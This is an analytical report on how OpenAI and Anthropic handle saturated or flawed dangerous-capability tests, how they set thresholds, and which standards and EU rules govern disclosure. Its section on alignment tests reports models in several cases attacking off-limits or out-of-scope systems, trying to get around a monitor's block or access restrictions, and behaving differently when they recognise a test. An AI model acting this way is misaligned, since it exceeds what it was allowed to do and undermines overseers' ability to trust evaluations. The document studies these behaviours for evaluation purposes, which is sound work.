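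| Saturation | Differences look too small | The model has reached the tested level, but may be far above it |
| Evaluation awareness in a test of conduct | Usually too favourable | Misbehaviour is stronger evidence than good behaviour |
| A weak proxy for the real skill | Unknown | The model's performance on the proxy, and little else |

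## Safety decisions that rested on retired tests

A developer can use a rule-out test to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because any model with the capability would pass the test and this model failed. For this to work, the test has to be easier than the dangerous task itself. Once a model passes, the developer can no longer say that it is below the threshold, but hasn't shown that it is above the threshold either, because a model that passes the easier test may still fail at the real task.

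After retiring a test, a lab can assume that the model has the capability the test measured and apply the stronger safeguards, build a harder test, or rely on judgement and indirect evidence. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic between them did all three.

A rule-out test can also mislead before it saturates if its grader rejects correct work. In February, Anthropic used 45 of the harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an early checkpoint for autonomy. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 of them on average, just short of the threshold of 22.5, or half. OpenAI's audit that month gives reason to suspect that the tests rejected some correct solutions. If three of the failures were due to unfair tests, Opus 4.6 solved more than half of the other 42 tasks. Such an error would have changed nothing in practice, because Anthropic had already met the security standard that the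 checkpoint required.

### Assuming the capability

As a precaution, OpenAI applies its High safeguards for biology to GPT-6 Astra. The High level concerns helping novices create known threats. OpenAI doubts two of the four tests, but this has little effect on the decision because it applies the safeguards either way. It says laboratory studies of how much the models help people may eventually change its conclusion.

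Anthropic reasoned similarly about CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold. It therefore treats Claude Opus 5 as having passed, because it had already treated Sonnet 4.6, a broadly less capable model, that way. Anthropic adds that a model's exact position relative to the threshold matters less once the safeguards are in place.

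This is harder to do at the higher thresholds, where the safeguards cost more and may not exist yet. In February, Anthropic expected to need much stronger safeguards for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development, but it had not worked out what they would be, apart from a minimum security standard. A developer in that position has a strong reason to look for evidence that it doesn't need those safeguards.

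### OpenAI's new tests for the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI thinks creative biological design is one of the main obstacles to reaching that level, so it tests skills that such design would need. It used three tests until Astra, when it retired two because of a leaked clue and a reliance on computer predictions, kept the third and added three new ones.

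The new tests use unpublished laboratory results from outside scientists, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. In all four, models make predictions about harmless or low-risk systems, and OpenAI treats skill at these predictions as a proxy for skill at more dangerous design work.

| Test | What the model predicts | Provisional threshold | Astra | Astra trained not to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
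| Viral shell assembly (kept) | Which altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will form properly | 0.60 | 0.528 | No separate score |
| Protein function (new) | How single mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cell entry (new) | How well certain viral proteins allow entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Co-evolution (new) | Which mutations will appear in bacteria-infecting viruses and their hosts' DNA | 9.40 (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 |

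Astra missed all four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The scales differ, so the size of each gap isn't obvious from the table. Astra came closest on viral shell assembly, where it covered about 77% of the distance between a simple baseline program's score of 0.288 and the threshold.

The co-evolution test score measures how little probability the model assigned to the mutations that later appeared. If OpenAI averages the score per mutation and uses natural logarithms, as is usual, even the better version of Astra would have to assign those mutations about 24 times as much probability to reach the threshold.

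OpenAI says the three new thresholds were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for co-evolution it also used a statistical baseline built from earlier mutations. It set the older test's threshold with guidance from internal and external experts. OpenAI calls all four thresholds preliminary. It is still working with specialists to refine the tests and cover more ways a model could be dangerous, and expects to change both the methods and the thresholds.

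OpenAI explains why a low score on the protein test is reassuring. The model receives measurements for about half of the mutations and has to predict the rest, which is a more constrained problem than designing something new. A model that does badly at this will probably do badly at design too. But a low score is reassuring only about dangers that depend on the tested skill. A model could be poor at these predictions and still help an expert plan experiments or get specialised software to work.

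SecureBio's results give some reason to take that possibility seriously. SecureBio had models independently rebuild biological AI programs from published papers. The version of Astra trained not to refuse reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's tests of viral shell assembly and cell entry, Astra and Sol scored almost the same. OpenAI's tests may therefore miss some of the improvement in practical research skill. However, on two of SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge, Astra scored about the same as Sol or lower.

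### Whether changing the tests changed the verdict

A developer that changes its tests while deciding whether a model is dangerous could pick tests that give the answer it wants. OpenAI addresses this suspicion by saying that it was already working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, and by publishing Astra's results on the retired tests as well.

Outsiders can't verify the first claim, but they can check the second against the scores. Astra fell below the threshold on all six tests, old and new, so no combination of them would have put it at Critical. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't drop a test to hide an alarming result. It adds little to the case that Astra is safe, because the retired tests had flaws of their own, and flaws can make a test impossible for any model to pass.

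OpenAI had more freedom in setting the thresholds. Astra would have exceeded a threshold of 0.50 on viral shell assembly and would have reached one of 0.40 on the protein test. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 14 experts gave their views before anyone knew Astra's scores, or how much they disagreed. The conclusion that Astra is below the threshold is well supported if most of them named figures well above 0.60, but if their answers ranged from 0.35 to 0.85, both the threshold and the conclusion are close to guesses.

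This matters more for the next model because OpenAI has promised to revise the thresholds. Suppose a successor scores 0.62 on viral shell assembly and OpenAI then raises the threshold to 0.70. OpenAI may have done so because it learned something about the test or because it wanted to avoid the consequences of the result. Readers could more easily tell which if OpenAI announced the new threshold and its reasons before testing the model.

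Anthropic has already made a threshold more permissive. In one trial, biology experts used a Claude model to help write a laboratory protocol, and graders counted the critical failures in each protocol. Fewer failures meant the model had helped more. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 failures out of 18 as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the figure to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts, because it thought this better reflected how hard it is to carry out a protocol in a real laboratory.

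The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the model did not cross either threshold. But results were getting close to the old one. Groups had averaged 8.4 failures with Opus 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Anthropic disclosed the old and new figures side by side, so readers can see that changing the threshold did not affect the outcome for Opus 4.6.

The time participants had may explain much of the difference between the models. The Opus 4 group had two days, the Opus 4.6 group three and the Opus 4.5 group four, and the number of failures fell with each extra day. Anthropic acknowledges that these conditions may have affected the results. A threshold for such a trial means little unless the time limit stays the same.

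Anthropic registered its criterion for another biology trial in advance. Twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology planned new biological workflows, some with a model's help and some with only the internet. To cross the threshold, the model had to make a significant difference and at least some participants had to succeed fully. Those with a model scored about twice as high as the others, but the expert graders didn't broadly judge any plan likely to succeed. The doubled scores alone could have looked like crossing the threshold, and the requirement for full success would have looked like an excuse if Anthropic had added it after seeing the results.

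### How Anthropic judged autonomy after its tests saturated

In February, Anthropic's policy set the relevant threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. By then, Opus 4.6 had passed the thresholds on most of the automated research tasks. A score below 0.6 on a second set of tasks would have ruled out the capability, but Anthropic reported 0.6124 for Opus 4.6 and 0.604 for Opus 4.5, so this test had also stopped ruling it out as of Opus 4.5.

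One result raised doubts about low scores in general. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up on a task that involved optimizing low-level code. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard harness and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. The standard result alone would have suggested that the model fell well short of 40 hours' expert work. Anthropic took the difference as a sign that its tools were limiting the model's performance.

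Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher if the tools around it were improved for three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

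Anthropic had a reason to follow up with the five who said yes, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that. But it doesn't report questioning the 11 who said no, some of whom might also have misunderstood the question. Checking only the inconvenient yes answers could lower their number but not raise it. The survey also had no threshold set in advance, so nobody can say how many yes answers would have changed the decision. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, zero yes answers would be compatible with about 17% of staff thinking the answer was yes.

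In the survey, staff said Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for much of the work but struggled to manage ambiguous, week-long tasks and to revise its plans when it learned something new. The automated tasks had missed these weaknesses, which short tasks with a fixed scoring rule can't easily reveal. Anthropic surveyed a broader group than in earlier surveys, which had concentrated on the heaviest users. This makes the sample more representative, but it also includes people who may know less about what the model can do.

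Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. It therefore prepared the report on sabotage risks that its policy requires once a model crosses the threshold, and it already met the other requirement, a security standard. The weakness of the survey mattered less because the required safeguards would have been in place even if this model had crossed the threshold.

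By July, Anthropic was using a different threshold. According to the Opus 5 card, a model now crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. Replacing an entire research staff is much harder than replacing one entry-level researcher. Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 is "not close" to substituting for its researchers, especially senior ones, therefore doesn't settle whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, which had been the difficult question in February.

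The most important evidence in July was again staff experience. Anthropic said its researchers had used Opus 5 extensively in their daily work, but reported no survey. For the second route, it relied partly on a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with a 95% range of 158.0 to 167.3, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Anthropic concluded that the two were about equally capable and saw no sign of further acceleration.

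An index is less exposed to a flaw in any one test, but as the best models saturate more of its benchmarks, their scores depend increasingly on the few that remain difficult. Anthropic calculated the range by repeating the estimate with random selections of its benchmarks, which doesn't account for errors that many benchmarks share. It also treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier model and left it out of the calculation of how fast progress was changing, although Opus 5 had nominally the highest score Anthropic had measured. The tiny lead over Mythos 5 may justify leaving Opus 5 out, but doing so meant that Opus 5 could not raise the measured rate of progress.

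Anthropic's other evidence came from internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. It said the speedup fell short of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and that the gains were concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. It publishes only part of this data, for competitive reasons. In the February survey, the median respondent had estimated a 100% gain in personal productivity from Opus 4.6. This is compatible with the July finding, because doubling each person's output may not double the pace of research if computing power or good ideas are scarce. But it suggests the measures are close enough to the threshold for outsiders to want to see the data.

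Anthropic said in February that it would discontinue the automated research tasks, but it still reported several of them for Opus 5 to compare it with older models. It stated that the suite "no longer provides evidence" that a model falls short of its risk thresholds. Opus 5 still missed two of the old thresholds. It passed 80.91% of the harder compiler tests, where the threshold was 90%, and its forecasting error was 5.68, where the threshold was 5.3. Mythos 5 had done better on both, so the retired tests could still be used to rank the two models.

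In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, complained that the autonomy tests were fully saturated, that Anthropic was "going on vibes" and that he saw no sign of a fix. "Fully" slightly exaggerates, given the two remaining tasks, and Anthropic did use some numbers. His main point is fair, because the evidence that Anthropic ranked highest is an impression that nobody outside the company can check. Experience of real work is probably a better guide than a set of short tasks to whether a model can replace a researcher, but it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic published regular surveys with the same questions and said in advance which answers would count as crossing the threshold.

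### Comparison with a stronger model

A developer can also argue that a new model is no more capable than an older one it already judged to be below the threshold. Anthropic made this argument for Opus 5 and CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 the weaker model because of how it behaved on longer, less structured work.

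Its main example was a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second. It repeatedly got stuck checking its own work, and in one run it did nothing for the last eight hours.

thezvi didn't accept the argument. He wrote that no sensible user would watch a model idle for eight hours without stepping in, and that better instructions or a lower effort setting might have fixed the problem. This is a strong objection for a safety test, where the question is what a determined person could get out of the model. The experiment is also very small, with one run for Mythos 5 and two for an unfinished version of Opus 5. Anthropic itself says in the same discussion that getting the most scientific help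 from a model is difficult even for experts, which is a reason not to read too much into a failed run.

However, CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace scarce experts, and a person who notices that the model is stuck and redirects it supplies part of that expertise. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the model can do alone than of how much it could help a skilled team.

Because of the comparison, Anthropic also skipped the trials with human participants and the expert attempts to misuse the model, which were the tests most likely to show whether the comparison was right. If several models in a row are judged this way, any mistake in the original judgement of the stronger model carries over to each of them.

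### Alignment tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness, unlike saturation, leaves the developer with a good score that it can rely on less. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one OpenAI test, models faced extremely difficult hacking challenges and could cheat by attacking a separate, off-limits system. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

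The card's September 9 caution about clean results applies to this test because it covers only two planted targets in unusually hard challenges. In the revision, OpenAI also tells readers to weigh clean results against the remaining failures in other tests, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI kept its conclusion that Astra is the better-aligned model, but it narrowed its claim about what the tests can support.

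OpenAI also tried to measure how much evaluation awareness mattered. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Astra and Sol each wrote the next turn, using simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI removed cases where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

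This check shows that openly expressed suspicion doesn't account for Astra's advantage, but it can't rule out suspicion that a model doesn't write down. In a separate comparison, another model tried to pick the real conversation from a pair and chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart, so the simulation was realistic but not perfect. The improvement was uneven, since Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

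Evaluation awareness can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security exercises and found that it attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, the number fell to two of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real systems.

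The institute was reluctant to excuse the attacks on those grounds. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted outside their scope. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks nothing is real is dangerous if it can mistake a real environment for a simulation. The institute was still running follow-up experiments to find out how much the belief affected Astra's actions.

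Anthropic made a milder concession about Opus 5, saying that it had found elevated evaluation awareness, though less than in some other recent models. It thought this was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. Its main precaution was to test the model in real sandboxes and on the company's own code, using material from real work sessions. It also monitored Opus 5 in internal use and found attempts to get around restrictions or gain improper access in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Evidence from real work is less vulnerable to evaluation awareness, but it covers only the situations that arise and the misbehaviour the monitor detects.

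How often a model says it is being tested is also an uncertain measure of its awareness. thezvi noted that Opus 5 said this less often than earlier models and warned that the drop has several possible explanations. He also reported that Opus 5 was slightly better than earlier models at identifying tests. If both findings are right, the lower rate may mean only that Opus 5 voices fewer of its suspicions.

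### What an alignment score measures

Anthropic described Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. thezvi objected that one could say for sure only that Opus 5 had the highest scores on the automated alignment tests, which he called "a very different fact about the world." He was questioning the tests' construct validity, that is, whether they measure alignment or only behaviour that usually accompanies it.

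In the system card, Anthropic reports that its audit found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Yet, as thezvi pointed out, the model also set a new high on a benchmark for avoiding overconfidence and nearly saturated it. He concluded that the benchmark must have a problem. The two findings could both be right if the benchmark and the audit covered different kinds of overconfidence, but then a near-perfect benchmark score is weak evidence that users can trust the model's confidence.

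Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the whole assessment before publication. According to thezvi, the review criticised the limited testing of agents working together and said the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and then withdrew them. Anthropic revised the text in response to the second point. thezvi thought the review should also have objected to Anthropic's reliance on automated scores. A reviewer from the same family of models may share the developer's assumptions about what counts as good behaviour, so it is better suited to catching omissions than to questioning the method.

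Despite the criticism, he accepted that the scores had improved substantially in ways that were unlikely to be deceptive, and that the behaviour Anthropic checks for had improved for practical purposes. The dispute is therefore about how widely the evidence applies. The audit gives customers some evidence about whether Opus 5 deletes files recklessly, but much less about how it would behave with much more power and little supervision.

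Another objection is that a test becomes weaker evidence when the developer uses it to guide training. If staff adjust a model until its score improves, the model may learn the behaviour the test rewards without the broader disposition the test was meant to detect. The commentator janus, whom thezvi quotes, called optimising against metrics practically unavoidable and argued that the serious mistake is to confuse the metrics with alignment.

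OpenAI reduced this problem by building some of its tests after Astra's training had finished. One tested whether the model would try to get around a block after a second AI system had stopped a risky command. Sol tried in 5% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did. Another tested whether the model would look for a way around a warning or an access restriction during office work. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI can't have trained Astra on these tests, so the results are better evidence that its good behaviour carries over to new situations.

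OpenAI is more guarded about the hacking test with the off-limits system. It developed that test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and says it did not create training tasks to target the test or reproduce the incident. But its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra's clean record may show that it learned a general rule, as intended, or that it learned to recognise situations like those in which it was penalised.

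Even a test written after training has this advantage for only one generation of models. Once OpenAI has seen that Astra ignores a warning in 19% of runs, it has good reason to work on that behaviour in the next model. A score of 2% for the successor would then be weaker evidence than Astra's 19%, unless OpenAI also reported results on a test it had not used in that work.

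## Standards and laws on disclosing flawed evaluations

A developer that stops trusting a test can help readers by stating the test's known flaws, giving a reason if it drops the test, correcting published scores, and keeping the old results available. Researchers have proposed rules for each of these steps, but mostly for the people who build datasets and benchmarks rather than the companies that publish scores on them. The European Union's AI Act binds the companies, but a voluntary code supplies much of the detail on how they should test their models.

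### Proposals for retiring datasets and benchmarks

In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues proposed a framework for deprecating datasets, or telling people to stop using them. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) lists its elements. The dataset's creators explain why they are withdrawing it, how they will do so and how they will limit any harm. They also set a timeline and let people who rely on the data appeal. Afterwards, they usually allow access only for research, legal or historical purposes, and researchers confirm in later papers that they aren't using a deprecated version. The listed elements don't include correcting results that have already been published.

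The check on later papers addresses the continued use of deprecated datasets, which *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes as not uncommon, even in peer-reviewed papers. The paper recommends that sites hosting datasets give every changed file a new version number and keep the deprecation report online with the original description. However, peer review can't keep a retired test out of a system card, because developers publish the cards themselves.

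*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 criteria for a good AI benchmark and scores 24 benchmarks against them. At least two of the researchers reviewed each benchmark and had to agree on the scores. For most of the 24, the developers didn't report the statistical significance of their results or make them easy to replicate. The criteria include discussing a benchmark's limitations and supplying a script that reproduces the first published results.

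Reuel and colleagues set no criteria for benchmark retirement because they couldn't assess it in benchmarks that were still active. Their only recommendation on retirement was that the makers of an unmaintained benchmark announce in its official materials that it has been retired, and they didn't ask makers to give a reason. They also wanted makers to label small changes, such as removing faulty prompts, and to release a new version after large ones.

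In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) filled this gap by adapting the dataset framework. They list seven possible grounds for retiring a benchmark: saturation, contamination, statistical bias, frequent labelling errors, tasks that no longer matter, assumptions that no longer hold, and words or labels whose meaning has changed. They set no numerical limits and expect precedents to build up, as in case law.

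A benchmark with a low average error rate can still be unreliable on a subject that matters for safety. A study of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, found errors in 6.49% of all questions but in 57% of the virology questions it analysed.

Under the proposal, the makers of a benchmark can retire all of it or only the faulty parts. They publish a report that gives the evidence, a timeline, any replacement and advice on how to interpret past results. If they have abandoned the benchmark or refuse to act, a government agency or industry panel can issue the report instead, and the makers can appeal.

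San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate this with two fictional reports about real flaws in SWE-bench. One sets a November 2025 deadline for users to move from the original benchmark to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified three months after that date, so naming a successor helps only if someone has checked it too. The report also describes the historical results as "no longer valid for comparison". That goes too far as general advice, because a reader who knows whether a test's errors raise or lower scores can still use an old score as a maximum or minimum.

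They also propose that the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, keep a list of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Companies selling models in the EU would have to update their model cards within a set time after a notice. The earlier proposals included no such duty to correct old documents. They also suggest blocking access to models tested on deprecated benchmarks, which is harder to defend. Developers have good reasons to keep running an old test alongside new ones, such as comparing new models with earlier ones, and a compulsory warning would protect readers while letting developers keep running the test.

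### A reporting standard for system cards

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a voluntary standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability, in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, each with a minimum for partial credit and further requirements for full credit. It assesses only the reporting, so a developer can earn full credit for describing a badly flawed test if it gives readers enough detail to see the flaws.

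Several of the criteria would have exposed problems in recent cards. To get full credit, a developer must say how it checked the answer key and what it did with ambiguous questions. If it uses only some of a test's questions, it must say how it chose them, which might have forced OpenAI to explain why its virology test had shrunk. It must also say which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether it set those scores before running the test. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra leaves unclear whether the company set its new biology thresholds before testing.

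STREAM's checklist has no item on dropping a test or correcting an old score. Assessors treat each report as self-contained and score only the tests that appear in it, so a developer loses no points for silently removing a test. Adding a criterion that asks developers to list the tests dropped since the previous report, with the reason for each, would fix this.

### How well system cards meet the standard

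Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed. For the OpenAI and Anthropic reports, two of the researchers scored each test independently. All three then settled the final scores and invited the companies to object.

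The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable STREAM criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological threats. No test in the Claude 4 report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. But for 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met at least part of the requirement, so each developer could improve its reporting a good deal by copying the others.

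None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They contained no example questions, no full account of elicitation (the methods used to get a model's best performance) and no clear statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without that statement, readers can't tell how much a safety decision depends on any one test, or whether the decision should change if that test turns out to be flawed.

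An undisclosed ceiling on a test can hide a newer model's progress. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version may already have been saturated, so a reader of OpenAI's report could have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

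SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have disclosed at the time that it had departed from that method. Readers would have needed a rule requiring OpenAI to update the card later, because a rule about what a card must contain on release day would not have covered this case.

Reed and colleagues had all helped to write STREAM, and they examined only three reports on one type of risk. They chose companies with relatively detailed reports, so the scores probably overstate how well the industry was reporting in early 2025. They also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The scores are weak evidence about cards from late 2026.

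Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, read eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta but did not score them. He considered a document strong if an outsider could follow the reasoning from a test result to a threshold, a safeguard and a release decision. He found a changelog and confidence intervals in Meta's report for its Muse Spark model. Google split its case for Gemini 3 Pro across a short model card, a separate safety report and a supplement on methods. This can make each document easier to read, but a correction to one may leave the old claim in another.

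### Official guidance on running tests

On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests, with comments open until March 31. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". According to Samadi, the draft asks evaluators to document how they intend to use their measurements and to qualify the claims they report. A developer could follow that advice by stating a test's known flaws beside its score.

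According to a comment from Princeton University, evaluators should choose benchmarks that suit their objectives under Practice 1.2 of the draft. This gives them a reason to stop using a benchmark that is no longer suitable, but they could replace it for the next model without telling readers what was wrong with it.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) gives more specific guidance to outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Under the guide, evaluators should check whether a benchmark is saturated before choosing it, and describe "any known limitations" in the documentation they keep with the code. If they find a fault during a run, they should document it, decide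 whether to repeat the affected part, and record what they did about it.

The guide recommends version numbers that distinguish redesigned tests from small additions and bug fixes, so that people can trace a result to the exact test that produced it. It also recommends keeping full logs, including the model's inputs and outputs and the grader's verdicts. Corrections often depend on such records. Anthropic, for example, could recheck its BrowseComp scores only because it still had a record of what its models had done during the test. But the guide doesn't recommend publishing the logs, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results.

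This table compares the proposals and guides with the four duties. None of them is legally binding.

| Text | Who should act | Known flaws | Reasons for dropping a test | Correcting published scores | Keeping old material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and colleagues (2022) | Dataset creators | As part of the reasons for withdrawal | Yes | Not among the listed elements | Restricted access to the dataset |
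| Reuel and colleagues | Benchmark makers | Yes | A notice, but no reason | Version labels for changed tests | Script that reproduces the first results |
| San Joaquin and colleagues | Benchmark makers and public bodies | Yes | Yes, with evidence | Advice on past results; developers update their cards | Archive of data and code |
| McCaslin and colleagues | AI developers | Limits of the test and checks on the answer key | No item | No item | No item |
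| International Network | Outside evaluators | Yes | Reasons for changes to the test set-up | Rerun affected parts if necessary | Full logs |

### Binding duties and the voluntary code in the EU

According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models to identify and reduce systemic risks, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties are binding, but the summary includes no separate duty to tell the public that an evaluation was flawed.

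The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, explains how a provider can meet its duties under the EU AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider may follow the code or show compliance in another way. The Act's rules have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, for example by demanding information or recalling a model. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the chapter said they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

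CSET says regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the law, but the code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that signs has less paperwork and more legal certainty, but a regulator can still object to its evaluations.

The code requires a company to explain changes to its safety framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. With every update, the company must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", a version number and the date. Under this rule, a company would have to explain why it removed a test named in its framework, but not a test that appears only in a system card.

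Companies must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate. The code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and changes in a model's capabilities, but not the discovery that an important test was broken. The list isn't exhaustive, however, and a company that relied on the test to show that a model was safe would have trouble arguing that the discovery didn't matter.

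According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the code also requires companies to show that their evaluations are reproducible and have internal and external validity. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the test is supposed to measure, and external validity means that it holds outside the test. OpenAI's protein-binding test, in which a variable name revealed the number of correct answers, had a problem with internal validity. The appendix also calls for elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares elicitation at eight developers. Weak elicitation is also a flaw because it can make a dangerous model score low.

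A company must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and must repeat it under the conditions in Measure 7.6 of the code. It may reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". A conclusion based on a discredited test seems unlikely to qualify, so regulators could cite this wording to justify demanding new evidence.

Companies report these assessments to the AI Office, which must respect commercial confidentiality. The office could therefore learn why a company abandoned a test without customers or outside researchers finding out. Confidential reporting suits hazardous details, but it doesn't help people who still quote the old score.

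Another part of the code, the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, commits companies to "drawing up and keeping up-to-date model documentation". A document is hardly up to date if it contains a score the company knows to be wrong. But that wording alone doesn't require the company to show what changed, so it could replace the score without telling readers.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model for companies that face several sets of rules. It draws mainly on the EU code and, to a lesser extent, on SB 53, California's law on transparency in frontier AI. It has one section on the contents of model reports and another on updating them. The section on updates is a useful starting point, because companies are more likely to correct old reports if someone is responsible for doing so.

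### What outsiders can check

Disclosure lets readers judge a test's flaws only if they can check the developer's claims. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results because they depend on Anthropic's internal software, private test methods, very large computing budgets, or settings that customers can't select. Simula found similar obstacles in the other companies' cards.

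Simula also criticised a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly notifying users. This makes independent checks harder to interpret, because a lower score on a rerun benchmark could come from the safeguard, a different harness or an error in Anthropic's figure. When Simula published its analysis, nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the benchmarks, because Anthropic had shut down both models to comply with a US export-control order.

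The analysis is more favourable on contamination. Simula judged that Anthropic disclosed more about it than OpenAI or Google, but also found that Anthropic had stopped publishing certain details. Nobody outside a company can search its training data, so readers can't recover those details by experiment and depend almost entirely on what the developer discloses about such faults.

Independent testing can make up for some of this. NIST has launched a programme to test models on data they have never seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secret questions protect against contamination, but they also prevent outside audits, so the public has to trust the test's owner to find mistakes. Aggarwal and Hu could check all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and found its flaws, because anyone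 could download the tasks.

### Costs of a duty to disclose

The strongest reason to require disclosure is that companies gain little from volunteering it. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that AI labs have few incentives to retire benchmarks on which their models do well. Retiring a benchmark can also undermine a company's earlier claims and interrupt a series of results that it uses in its publicity. OpenAI's public audits of SWE-bench show that a developer will sometimes disclose flaws anyway, but in both audits OpenAI mainly complained that the tests rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were.

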